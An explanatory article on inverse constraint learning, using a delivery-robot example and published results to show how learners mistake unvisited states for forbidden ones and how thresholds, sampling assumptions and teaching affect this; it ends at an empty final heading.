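# False prohibitions learned from states that demonstrators never visited

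## Why a state goes unvisited

Inverse constraint learning is a family of methods for inferring unwritten rules by watching people who follow them. The learner is a program that compares recordings of competent people at work with what would have served their purpose best, then infers rules that would explain the difference. The methods come from robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of software agents by reward), where engineers often want a machine to respect limits that nobody has managed to write down in full.

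Suppose a company records sixty rounds by its human couriers in a large office building, and a delivery robot has to learn from these recordings where it may not go. The recordings contain no visits to the server room, which is off limits, or to the east corridor, where the offices were empty that month and received no parcels. If the robot treats the two absences alike, it will mark both places as forbidden and will not deliver to the east corridor when tenants move in.

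### What the learner knows

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here mostly the robot's position. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as turning left. The *reward* is a number that scores states and actions by how well they serve the purpose of the work, such as parcels delivered minus the time taken. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions by a person or system that the learner assumes follows the unknown rules. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids certain states or actions, whatever their reward.

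A low reward and a constraint can produce the same behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe two routes to a goal. The short route earns 10 and passes through a particular state, while the long route earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrator always takes the long route. The state may be forbidden, or passing through it may carry a hidden penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. If the long route's reward then drops to 8, an agent that has learned the penalty takes the short route, which still earns 8.5 after the penalty, but an agent that has learned the constraint keeps taking the long route, however low its reward falls.

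Demonstrations alone cannot separate these two explanations, so researchers usually assume that the learner knows the reward and lacks only the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes a known cost function for this reason. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also assumes a known reward in its main setting, but drops the assumption that the learner knows how the system moves from one state to the next. In its formulation, the demonstrator maximises the sum of rewards r(x, u) over states x and actions u, subject to c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step. The learner has to recover c from r and the resulting trajectories.

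The learner also needs a model of what people would do if no unknown rule existed. This *nominal model* consists of the environment and the reward before the learner adds any unknown constraints. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. They count both limits as constraints, and recordings of the car would show both in the same way, as values that never occur.

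Some methods treat learning a constraint as a classification problem. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate, as sharply as possible, the states a reward-seeking policy visits from the states the expert visits. The training data for such a classifier includes which states the expert visited, but not why the expert did not visit the others.

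### Reasons for an absence

An *unvisited state* is one that appears in no demonstration, for whatever reason. A *false prohibition* is a permitted state or action that the learner marks as forbidden. Demonstrations alone don't establish whether an unvisited state is forbidden. Chou and colleagues show this on a grid of 25 cells, some of them forbidden. Four safe demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited, and any combination of those eight could be forbidden, so 256 (2 to the power of 8) sets of forbidden cells fit the data. Adding what is known about the cost of each route reduces the 256 to three. Whether a prohibition is true therefore depends on why no demonstrator visited the state.

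Sometimes nobody went because a rule kept them out. The server room is such a case, and a prohibition there is true.

Other states are permitted, but demonstrators prefer to avoid them. The goods lift takes four minutes to arrive, so couriers carry small parcels up the stairs. If the reward counts waiting time, the nominal model predicts that couriers will avoid the lift, and no prohibition is needed to explain its absence from the data. If the reward leaves out waiting time, the model doesn't predict the avoidance, and a prohibition becomes the obvious but false explanation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. Its algorithm adds a constraint when doing so improves its fit to the data by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the algorithm will mark a tile as impassable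 when the experts only disliked it.

The east corridor belongs to a third group, states that lie off the route of the tasks shown. Shah and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated world of six by six tiles. Two kinds of expert travelled from the top left corner to the bottom right, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and neither could cross water. From ten trajectories of each kind, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several tiles that were not water, including an ordinary one at the top right where neither expert had any reason to go. The paper attributes these errors to limited coverage, *coverage* being how much of the permitted state space the demonstrations pass through. Even in a world this small, experts with two different preferences evidently did not cover all the permitted tiles.

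Demonstrators can reach some states only by passing through a forbidden one. For example, if a supply cupboard's only door opens off a server room that couriers may not enter, no courier will ever appear in the cupboard, even though no rule forbids it. A learned prohibition on the cupboard would be false, but harmless unless someone added a second door. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can establish with certainty that a state is forbidden only if it lies no farther from the forbidden region's edge than the system can move in one time step. States deeper inside that edge could be forbidden or permitted, and the demonstrations would be the same.

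A safe demonstrator never visits states that lead unavoidably to a forbidden one. A driver who never hits a tree, for example, is never a metre away from one and heading for it at high speed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a demonstrator who avoids only the crash has the same best policies as one who avoids every state from which the crash is inevitable, so safe demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish the two rules. The wider prohibition is effectively true for that driver in that car. With better brakes, some of those states become harmless, and a prohibition carried over from the old car is then false.

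Habit is harder to detect. The couriers may have learned their rounds when the west stairwell was closed for repairs, and kept to them after it reopened. Liu and colleagues describe a standard assumption that experts choose somewhat imperfectly, so every permitted action has a probability above zero. Given enough recordings, every permitted action would then eventually appear. People with settled habits do not behave like that. Another thousand rounds by the same couriers would still not include the stairwell, and a learned prohibition on it would still be false.

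By contrast, more demonstrations do help when a state goes unvisited by chance. If one round in twenty passes the post room on the third floor, the probability that twenty independent rounds all miss it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. With sixty rounds, it is below 5 percent. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the algorithm wrongly marked the largest share of permitted tiles as prohibited when it had very few demonstrations, and the share fell and levelled off as they added more.

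Lastly, a demonstrator may have visited the state in a recording that a curator later deleted. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) discards every trajectory that breaks a known constraint before it infers the unknown ones. This is reasonable, but it also discards the permitted states in those trajectories. If a courier delivered something to the east corridor and later left a trolley across a fire door, the curator would delete the whole round, including the visit to the corridor. Whether the resulting prohibition is false depends on why the curator deleted the rounds. If they were deleted for entering the server room, that room really is off limits.

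### Two errors and two rates

The opposite of a false prohibition is a *missed constraint*, a forbidden state or action that the learner leaves unmarked. Scobee and Sastry report one in a simulated grid where the agent travels from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The grid's rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. Their method missed this rule because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was not surprising. The same requirement that an absence be surprising prevents a false prohibition on the east corridor.

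Both errors can occur in one result. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it. A looser threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more cells outside it.

Two rates describe how often a learner forbids too much, and they differ in what they divide by. Take an imaginary floor of 100 cells:

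| | Marked forbidden | Left unmarked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permitted in fact | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Forbidden in fact | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted states that the learner marks as forbidden, here 3 out of 90, or about 3 percent. The *false discovery rate* is the share of marked states that are permitted, here 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. The single forbidden state left unmarked is a missed constraint and counts toward neither rate.

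Published results also show a gap between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. Over 50 simulated runs, Shah and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 2 percent. On average, 86.9 percent of the states their algorithm marked as forbidden truly were, so the false discovery rate was about 13 percent. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular "no entry" mark needs the false discovery rate, because the false positive rate alone would make the mark look more reliable than it is.

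A large permitted area makes the false positive rate look even better. When Shah and colleagues enlarged their grid from 25 tiles to 100 and kept the number of demonstrations at 20, the rate rose only slightly, which they present as robustness. But a nearly level rate on four times as many tiles means that roughly four times as many tiles were wrongly prohibited. Scobee and Sastry use "false positive rate" for the proportion of selected constraints that are not real, which is the false discovery rate as defined here, so their figure isn't comparable with one from Shah and colleagues under the same name.

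### Why the error tends to persist

A missed constraint tends to be discovered when the robot violates it. If the robot enters the server room, an alarm goes off or an engineer complains, and the company learns of the gap, though possibly after serious damage. No alarm goes off when the robot needlessly avoids the east corridor. Its logs contain no incidents and no visits to the corridor, just as they would if the corridor really were forbidden.

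A single recorded demonstration that passes through the corridor would remove it from the list of candidate prohibitions, because Scobee and Sastry's method never selects a constraint that conflicts with a demonstration, and Shah and colleagues consider only states that no expert visited. But the robot will not produce that demonstration, because it has learned not to go there. If the company retrains the robot on its own logs as though they were demonstrations, the false prohibition will appear better supported. Sixty rounds without a visit might have been chance. After ten thousand more, chance looks like a poor explanation, although the robot avoided the corridor in those new rounds only because of the original mistake.

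Exploration during training does not necessarily help. In a running example from Liu and colleagues, the learner first tries the direct path to the goal, finds that the expert went another way, and marks the region it has just crossed as infeasible. In this example, the learner's own visit counts as evidence against the region, because only a visit by the expert can show that the region is feasible.

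Some designs deliberately make the agent avoid undemonstrated states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes keeping the estimated value of actions in undemonstrated states below that of demonstrated ones, in expectation, so that the agent becomes unlikely to follow trajectories the experts never showed. This is a sensible precaution where an unfamiliar state might be dangerous, but it probably also means that the agent rarely finds out when the state was safe. The methods' design gives reason to expect such mistakes to last, but how long they last in working systems has to be measured. The correction has to come from outside the agent's own experience, for instance from a courier who has a parcel for the east corridor, or from a tenant who asks why the post never arrives.

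## How fitting constraints to demonstrations forbids unvisited states

The false prohibition on the east corridor arises when the learner fits constraints to its recordings. Scobee and Sastry's method for this step is the basis for much of the later work. It calculates how probable the recorded demonstrations would be under each possible set of constraints, then selects the set that makes them most probable, an approach called *maximum likelihood*. Unless something restricts the choice, the selected set forbids everything that no demonstrator did.

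### How probable a demonstration is

The calculation needs a model of how people choose among routes. Scobee and Sastry took theirs from earlier work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people lean towards higher reward and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. If a trajectory ξ (one complete path) earns a total reward R(ξ), its probability is

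P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, to the power of x. One more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable, so good routes are common and bad ones are rare but never impossible. A multiplier on the reward, β in the paper, sets how consistently people choose well. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect choices. The formula is exact only where every action has a certain outcome.

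Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all paths that the environment allows within a time limit. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now suppose the learner forbids a set C of *state-action pairs*, each pair being a state together with an action available in it. Every path that contains a forbidden pair drops out of the sum, which becomes the smaller number Z(C). The remaining paths keep their rewards and divide all the probability among themselves, so each becomes more probable than before. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole collection D is

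P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

as long as no demonstration contains a forbidden pair. If one does, the probability is zero, because the model now treats something that happened as impossible.

The numerator of this fraction is the same for every C because the demonstrations and their rewards are already known, so only Z(C) varies. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) identifies the best constraint set as the one with the smallest Z(C) among those that rule out no demonstration. Scobee and Sastry express the same condition in terms of the nominal model, where the best set removes the paths with the greatest combined probability without removing any path that a demonstrator took. They also treat all constraint sets as equally plausible beforehand, so the set with the highest likelihood is also the most probable given the demonstrations.

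### An example with three routes

Suppose a courier can reach the lobby through the server room for a reward of −2, along the hallway for −3, or through the car park for −6. Ten couriers make the trip, and all take the hallway.

| Route | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability with no prohibition | Probability with the server room forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Server room | 2 | 0.1353 | 72.1% | 0% |
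| Hallway | 3 | 0.0498 | 26.5% | 95.3% |
| Car park | 6 | 0.0025 | 1.3% | 4.7% |

With no prohibition, the probability that all ten take the hallway is 0.265 to the power of 10, or less than two in a million. Forbidding the server room raises it to about 62 percent. Forbidding the car park as well leaves the hallway as the only route and raises the probability to 100 percent, so maximum likelihood estimation yields both prohibitions.

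The evidence for forbidding the server room is much stronger than the evidence for forbidding the car park. Forbidding the server room makes the data about 355,000 times as probable. Also forbidding the car park makes the data only a further 1.6 times as probable, because there is a 62 percent chance that all ten couriers would avoid that long detour even if it were open to them.

Natural logarithms are convenient for measuring these gains because the logarithm of the total probability is a sum with one term for each demonstration. Forbidding the server room gains 1.28 per demonstration, and then forbidding the car park as well gains another 0.049. Pure maximum likelihood accepts any gain above zero, so it forbids both places even though the first gain is 26 times the second.

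### Why the best fit forbids everything unobserved

In any environment, forbidding a state that no demonstrator visited rules out none of the demonstrations, so it cannot reduce the probability of the data. If the model gives people any chance of visiting that state, forbidding it makes Z(C) smaller and the data more probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, the optimum is always to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations.

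For the delivery robot, this would rule out more than the east corridor. If couriers always turned right at a certain junction, turning left there would also be forbidden, even if both turns led to corridors they used every day. More recordings would remove some prohibitions, but anything still unobserved would remain forbidden.

Researchers call forbidding every unvisited state a trivial solution, since finding it requires only a list of the states missing from the data. Liu and colleagues note that this solution also exists where states vary continuously, as a car's speed and position do. None of the recorded demonstrations enters a forbidden state, so the learner cannot discover the mistake by checking the constraints against them.

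A similar problem affects limits on risk. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to environments where actions have uncertain outcomes and the learner must estimate how much risk of entering a dangerous state an expert would accept. They prove that tightening this limit never lowers the likelihood as long as the demonstrations still comply, so their algorithm chooses the tightest such limit, subject to a floor that prevents neighbouring states from losing all their actions. Suppose an expert would accept a 25 percent risk but never had reason to take more than 10 percent. If the floor is below 10 percent, the algorithm will set the limit at 10 percent.

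### Restricting what the learner may forbid

Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid the trivial solution. One is to use knowledge of the system to draw up a library of plausible constraints and let the learner choose only from it. An engineer might list rooms with card readers, fire doors and areas near heavy machinery. An ordinary corridor would not be on the list, so the robot could not forbid it however few couriers went there. But the robot also could not learn a real rule that the engineer had not anticipated.

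Another approach is to penalise large constraint sets, so that a prohibition is added only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Scobee and Sastry suggest this in words but warn that the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. A grid of just 81 cells has 2^81 possible sets of forbidden cells, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

Liu and colleagues maximize the logarithm of the probability removed by the constraints, minus a penalty of α times the number of constraints, where α is a weight that the engineer chooses. In the three-route example, any α above about 0.018 leaves the car park open. But if the learner forbids nothing, the removed probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The optimum of the formula as written therefore contains at least one prohibition whenever some unvisited state is available to forbid, even if the demonstrators were under no unknown rule.

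Scobee and Sastry's remedy is to add constraints one at a time and stop early. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action, or one *feature*, meaning a property that several states or actions share, such as a type of floor. The learner calculates each candidate's *touch probability*, the chance under its current model that one demonstration passes through the state or contains the action or feature. This calculation counts each path at most once. If a courier crosses a corridor five times on one round, forbidding the corridor still rules out only one round.

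The learner discards any candidate that conflicts with a demonstration, forbids the remaining candidate with the highest touch probability, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats. This procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the largest immediate gain at each step and never reconsiders. Scobee and Sastry prove that it still comes reasonably close to the best possible fit. After two steps, it has removed at least 75 percent as much probability as the best pair of constraints would, and the guarantee never falls below about 63 percent for longer lists. The guarantee covers only the fit, so a set of constraints can fit almost as well as possible and still forbid the car park.

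The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. Scobee and Sastry base theirs on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a path's observed frequency to its probability under the model, averaged over the data, and it is zero if the frequencies and probabilities match exactly. In the three-route example, the divergence starts at 1.33, falls to 0.049 once the server room is forbidden, and reaches zero once the car park is forbidden too.

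The learner stops adding constraints when the best remaining candidate would reduce the KL divergence by no more than a threshold d. With d set at 0.1, it forbids the server room but not the car park. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure over the probability of the whole set of demonstrations because that probability depends on the set's size, even when all the demonstrations are equally probable.

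### What a given threshold lets through

The threshold becomes easier to interpret when expressed as a touch probability. Suppose a candidate state has touch probability p and no demonstrator visited it. Forbidding it removes a share p of the total probability, so the model divides the probability of every remaining path by 1 − p. All the demonstrated paths are among those that remain. The logarithm of each one's probability therefore rises by −ln(1 − p), and the KL divergence falls by the same amount. The learner accepts the prohibition if

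−ln(1 − p) > d, or equivalently p > 1 − exp(−d).

At d = 0.1, a state exceeds the threshold if the probability p that a demonstration touches it is above 9.5 percent. If the state is permitted, the chance that N independent demonstrations all miss it is (1 − p)^N, which equals exp(−dN) for a state exactly at the threshold.

The table below applies these formulas to several thresholds. The figures are calculated from the method's equations, assuming that the nominal model correctly predicts where people would go. Scobee and Sastry do not report these figures.

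| Threshold d | Touch probability must exceed | Chance that 10 demonstrations miss a permitted state at the threshold | Demonstrations needed to bring that chance to 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 90% | 300 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 61% | 60 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 37% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.7% | 6 |
| 2.0 | 86.5% | almost zero | 2 |

Shah and colleagues, whose algorithm uses the same greedy step, cite 0.01 to 2 as the effective range for the threshold in the literature. At 0.01, a learner will forbid an unvisited state that it expected 1 percent of couriers to pass through, while at 2 the figure rises to about 86 percent. In the paper's tests on a grid of 25 tiles, a threshold of 2 consistently gave the lowest false positive rate. That threshold probably also misses more real constraints, because few forbidden states lie on 86 percent of the routes people would otherwise take. Shah and colleagues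 also observe that where many alternative routes exist, removing one state changes the fit very little unless the state is a bottleneck. The learner could therefore easily miss a real prohibition in the middle of a large open hall.

Because d applies to the gain per demonstration, the same value gives much less protection when there are fewer demonstrations. At d = 0.1, a permitted state at the threshold has a 37 percent chance of going unvisited in ten demonstrations, but less than one chance in 10,000 in a hundred. An engineer who takes the value 0.1 from a study with a hundred demonstrations and uses it with ten is therefore running a much weaker test.

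If the threshold applied to the total gain over all demonstrations instead, this chance would not depend on the number of demonstrations. A total gain of 3 always corresponds to about a 5 percent chance that every demonstration missed the state by coincidence. The two versions are easy to confuse because Shah and colleagues first state their stopping rule in terms of the total, then explain that they divide by the number of demonstrations before comparing the gain with the threshold. Without that division, a threshold of 0.1 would accept prohibitions even when there was a 90 percent chance that every demonstration missed the state by coincidence.

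The formula also helps to explain their results. In the 50 simulated runs, which used a threshold of 0.05, about 13 percent of the states marked as forbidden were really permitted. With the 20 demonstrations in their main set-up, a permitted state at that threshold would go unvisited about 37 percent of the time. Some false prohibitions were therefore to be expected, though the formula is only a rough guide because their algorithm also has to estimate the preferences of two kinds of expert.

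A correct prohibition can also push a false one over the threshold. In the three-route example, forbidding the server room raises the car park's touch probability from 1.3 percent to 4.7 percent, because the model shifts the server room's probability to the remaining routes. At a threshold of 0.02, the learner would not forbid the car park at first, since doing so would gain only 0.013. After forbidding the server room, it would forbid the car park as well, even though the couriers' behaviour had not changed.

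McPherson and colleagues simulated 100 demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of slipping in a random direction. The first five constraints that their algorithm added were real, and the sixth was false. The first three made the demonstrations far more probable, but the gains dropped off after the fourth. The false constraint lay right on the boundary of the area that the demonstrations covered, while real constraints farther out remained undetected. This pattern is probably typical of the method, because states just beyond the demonstrated area are easier to reach than more distant ones and so tend to have higher touch probabilities, whether or not a rule forbids them.

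### Results on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry tested the threshold on the 9-by-9 grid where their method missed the rule against moving up and to the left. The agent could move one cell in any of eight directions, and its reward was minus the distance travelled. Some cells had a feature labelled green or blue. From 100 demonstrations, with d = 0.1, the method identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden states, all of which were real constraints.

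They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each combination. Lower thresholds raised the false discovery rate (which they call the "false positive rate"), and more demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very low even though the false discovery rate was high, because the model closely reproduced the recorded behaviour by forbidding most of the alternatives.

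*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) also found that false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations, using a method that learns *soft* constraints, which people may sometimes break. It uses yet another definition of the false positive rate: the number of absent constraints whose learned probability exceeds the true one by more than a chosen tolerance, divided by the number of constraints. At a tolerance of 0.2, the method almost never added a constraint that wasn't there, even from few demonstrations. But 0.2 was also the tolerance that gave the lowest rate, so the result may look somewhat better than it would have at a value fixed in advance.

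Scobee and Sastry tested the method on human behaviour with 16 volunteers. They first recorded people crossing an empty floor and used those walks to estimate a reward based on distance. They then put an obstacle in the way and looked for constraints that would explain how the new walks differed. Estimating the reward from people doing the same task in the same place removes some of the guesswork about it.

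The method missed some of the obstacle's cells because, once it had marked enough of the others, the model assigned little probability to walks through the rest, so forbidding them would have improved the fit too little. This may do no harm for a robot planning similar walks, but a robot that started from a different side might reach the unmarked cells.

The method wrongly marked three cells as forbidden. The threshold was 0.1, so the model must have predicted that more than 9.5 percent of walkers would cross each of these cells when the method added it. If each volunteer contributed one walk, there is about a 20 percent chance that none of the 16 would cross a permitted cell at exactly that level. With many cells around the obstacle, a few such absences could easily arise by chance. People may also have stayed farther from the obstacle than a reward learned on an empty floor would predict.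 The published result does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Extending the method to neural networks

Calculating a touch probability for every candidate works on a small grid, but not for a robot whose joints can take any position. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) kept the same likelihood and replaced the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Multiplying these numbers along a path gives a score for whether the whole path is permitted.

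Training alternates between two steps. The first finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward while satisfying the network's current constraints. The second raises the network's output for what the experts did and lowers it for what the learner's policy did. Where the two overlap, the adjustments tend to cancel out, but Liu and colleagues warn that overlaps can also produce conflicting updates and cause the network to misclassify safe states. The output falls where only the learner goes, so absence from the demonstrations again counts as evidence of a prohibition. Neither adjustment applies directly to a state that both the experts and the learner avoid, so the output there depends on how the network generalises from other states.

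Anwar and colleagues discourage excessive prohibitions by adding a term that rewards outputs close to 1. The term plays a similar role to the threshold d, but its weight, which they set at 0.5 or 0.6, does not translate simply into a touch probability. An engineer therefore cannot easily tell from the weight how surprising an absence must be before the network treats it as a rule. The term also covers only paths taken by the experts or the learner, so it does not directly protect states that neither has visited.

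Their experiments included a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose reward grew with its distance from the starting point. The hidden rule forbade it from going more than three units backwards. They compared their method with two others. One was a plain classifier trained to distinguish expert paths from the paths of an agent that ignored the rule. The other was adapted from *adversarial* imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. On the original task, the adversarial method performed as well as theirs.

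The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues gave the learned constraints to two other robots, a simple point that earned its reward by moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the constraints from their own method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With the constraints from either comparison method, the robots never broke the hidden rule, but earned less than robots trained without any knowledge of it. The paper's explanation is that both comparison methods had forbidden too many state-action pairs. The number of violations could not have revealed this, because a robot that hardly moves commits none. The adversarial method's reward on the original task could not have revealed it either, because that task didn't require the robot to go where the false prohibitions were.

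This is evidence that the likelihood method with a penalty can forbid less than a plain classifier does, at least for one simple boundary and two new robots. It doesn't show how many false prohibitions remained in the network that performed well, because a robot can earn a high reward without visiting most of the permitted space.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still counted the methods of Scobee and Sastry and of Anwar and colleagues among the main examples of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. They criticised this family of methods for relying on extensive exploration, during which the learner may break the rules it is trying to infer, and for offering few guarantees that the recovered constraints are accurate. Liu and colleagues classified both methods, and that of McPherson and colleagues, as designed for demonstrations with full coverage. Sixty courier rounds recorded while the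 offices on the east corridor were empty do not provide full coverage.

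## Finding out how the demonstrations were chosen

Sixty recordings could lack a visit to the east corridor for several reasons. The couriers may have been on ordinary errands, going wherever the parcels were addressed. A supervisor may have walked the building to show a new employee everywhere couriers are allowed to go. Or an engineer may have picked the sixty quickest rounds out of several hundred. The recordings could look much the same in each case, but the missing corridor would be strong evidence that it is off limits if they came from the supervisor's tour, and weak evidence if they came from ordinary errands. If they were the quickest rounds, the corridor might be missing only because it is far from the post room.

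### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists who study how people generalise from examples distinguish two assumptions about where examples come from. Take a hypothesis h about the rule, here a set of permitted rooms, and write |h| for the number of rooms in it. Under *strong sampling*, each example is a random draw from the permitted set. The probability of seeing room x is then

P(x | h) = 1/|h| if h permits x, and 0 otherwise.

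For n independent examples that h permits, the probability is (1/|h|)^n. Under *weak sampling*, the examples arise in some way that has nothing to do with the rule, and the learner then finds out that each of them was permitted. In that case

P(x | h) = 1 if h permits x, and 0 otherwise,

however many rooms h permits.

Suppose a floor has ten rooms, and ten recorded visits all fall in the same five. A narrow rule permits only those five, while a wide rule permits all ten. Under strong sampling, the visits have a probability of (1/5)^10 if the narrow rule holds and (1/10)^10 if the wide one does. The visits are therefore 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable under the narrow rule. Each visit doubles the ratio, because under the wide rule it had an even chance of falling in one of the other five rooms. Under weak sampling, the ratio is 1 to 1, and more visits to the same five rooms would not change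 it.

Strong sampling favours smaller sets, a tendency known as the *size principle*. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use it to help explain how people learn moral distinctions. It creates a problem for a learner of constraints, because the smallest set that contains every recorded visit always fits best, and that set is the trivial solution again.

A ratio of 1,024 to 1 is also less conclusive than it sounds. There are 252 ways to choose five rooms out of ten, and the learner picked out these five after seeing the visits. Suppose the learner initially thought the rule was equally likely to permit all ten rooms or some unknown five. Each five-room rule then started with 1/252 of the wide rule's probability, and after ten visits the narrow rule is only about 4 times as probable as the wide one. Under weak sampling, the wide rule is still 252 times as probable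 as the narrow one.

Parcel deliveries fit weak sampling if senders ignore the access rules and the log includes the parcels that couriers returned. If the log shows ten deliveries and no returns, the addresses explain where the couriers went, and both rules predict no returns. But if the software drops returned parcels from the log, the remaining entries are a sample from the permitted rooms only, as in strong sampling, and any number of parcels for the other five rooms may have been returned unrecorded. If senders use all ten addresses equally often, the same ten entries now favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1.

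If senders rarely write to the other five rooms, the ratio is much lower. For example, if those rooms normally receive 5 percent of the post between them, the narrow rule makes the ten entries (1/0.95)^10, or about 1.7, times as probable.

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood works the same way. Dividing by Z(C) treats each demonstration as a draw from the permitted paths, weighted by reward, so their method assumes strong sampling with unequal weights. This assumption is reasonable if people chose freely among the permitted routes and the reward describes what they wanted. If a delivery schedule sent them to certain rooms for reasons the reward leaves out, the formula still counts every round as evidence that the rooms they missed are prohibited.

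When an event has not occurred, people can conclude either that it is possible but hasn't happened yet, or that it never happens. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) uses a Bayesian analysis to compare how well each explanation predicts the data. Under this analysis, an absence should be stronger evidence that the event never happens if the absence was less probable in advance. The paper tested this prediction in two experiments on people's judgements. Scobee and Sastry's touch probability applies the same idea to constraints, giving more weight to a state's absence if a demonstration was more likely to pass through that state.

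### When a teacher chooses the examples

A supervisor giving a tour picks rooms that will give the new courier the right idea of the rule, rather than picking at random, so the courier can also learn from the rooms she leaves out. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) describes a model of this kind of teaching. The teacher selects examples in proportion to how strongly each would lead the learner to believe the true hypothesis, and the learner interprets them with that in mind.

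Suppose a supervisor has time to show only one of two rooms, A and B. Either only A is permitted or both are, and the learner starts with even odds. If the supervisor chose at random among the permitted rooms, a visit to A would favour "only A" by 2 to 1. But a helpful supervisor who knew that both were permitted would show B more often, because showing B proves that both are permitted. Applying the model once lowers her chance of showing A from 1/2 to 1/4, so a visit to A now favours "only A" by 4 to 1. If she expects the learner to reason like this and chooses accordingly, the ratio rises to 6 to 1. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 8 to 1, and it keeps growing with each further round.

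The inference depends on the teacher knowing the rule and being free to show all of it. Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether young children are sensitive to this. They built a toy from plastic pipes with four hidden functions: one tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played music and a pair of tubes contained mirrors. In the first experiment, 85 children aged four to six took part at a science museum. For 25 of them, the experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked, then made it squeak. For 20 others, she did the same but broke off at once, saying that she had forgotten to write something down. For another 20, she pretended to find the toy and make it squeak by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. The experimenter then invited every child to play and work out how the toy worked.

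In the second experiment, with 64 children, the experimenter taught the squeak directly to the child, to another child nearby, or to the child's parent. In a fourth condition, she made the toy squeak for her own enjoyment while the child watched.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *First experiment* | | | |
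| A complete lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| A lesson to the child | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson to the child's parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| The experimenter pleasing herself | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

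In the first experiment, all the children except those in the last group saw the same tube squeak, but they explored least after a complete lesson. An interruption of a few seconds weakened the effect, presumably because the teacher might have had more to show. In the second experiment, children who overheard a lesson restricted their play much more when the pupil was another child, who probably knew about as much as they did, than when the pupil was an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues could not entirely rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent, but they thought it unlikely because the children learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

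These children inferred that the toy did nothing else, but the experiments give no sign that they thought the light or the music was forbidden. The experiments do show that it can be reasonable to read meaning into an omission, and how the same reasoning can go wrong. The experimenter had deliberately taught only one of the toy's four functions, so the children who trusted the lesson most were misled, and because they explored less, they were also less likely to find out.

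### What people assume about unmentioned actions

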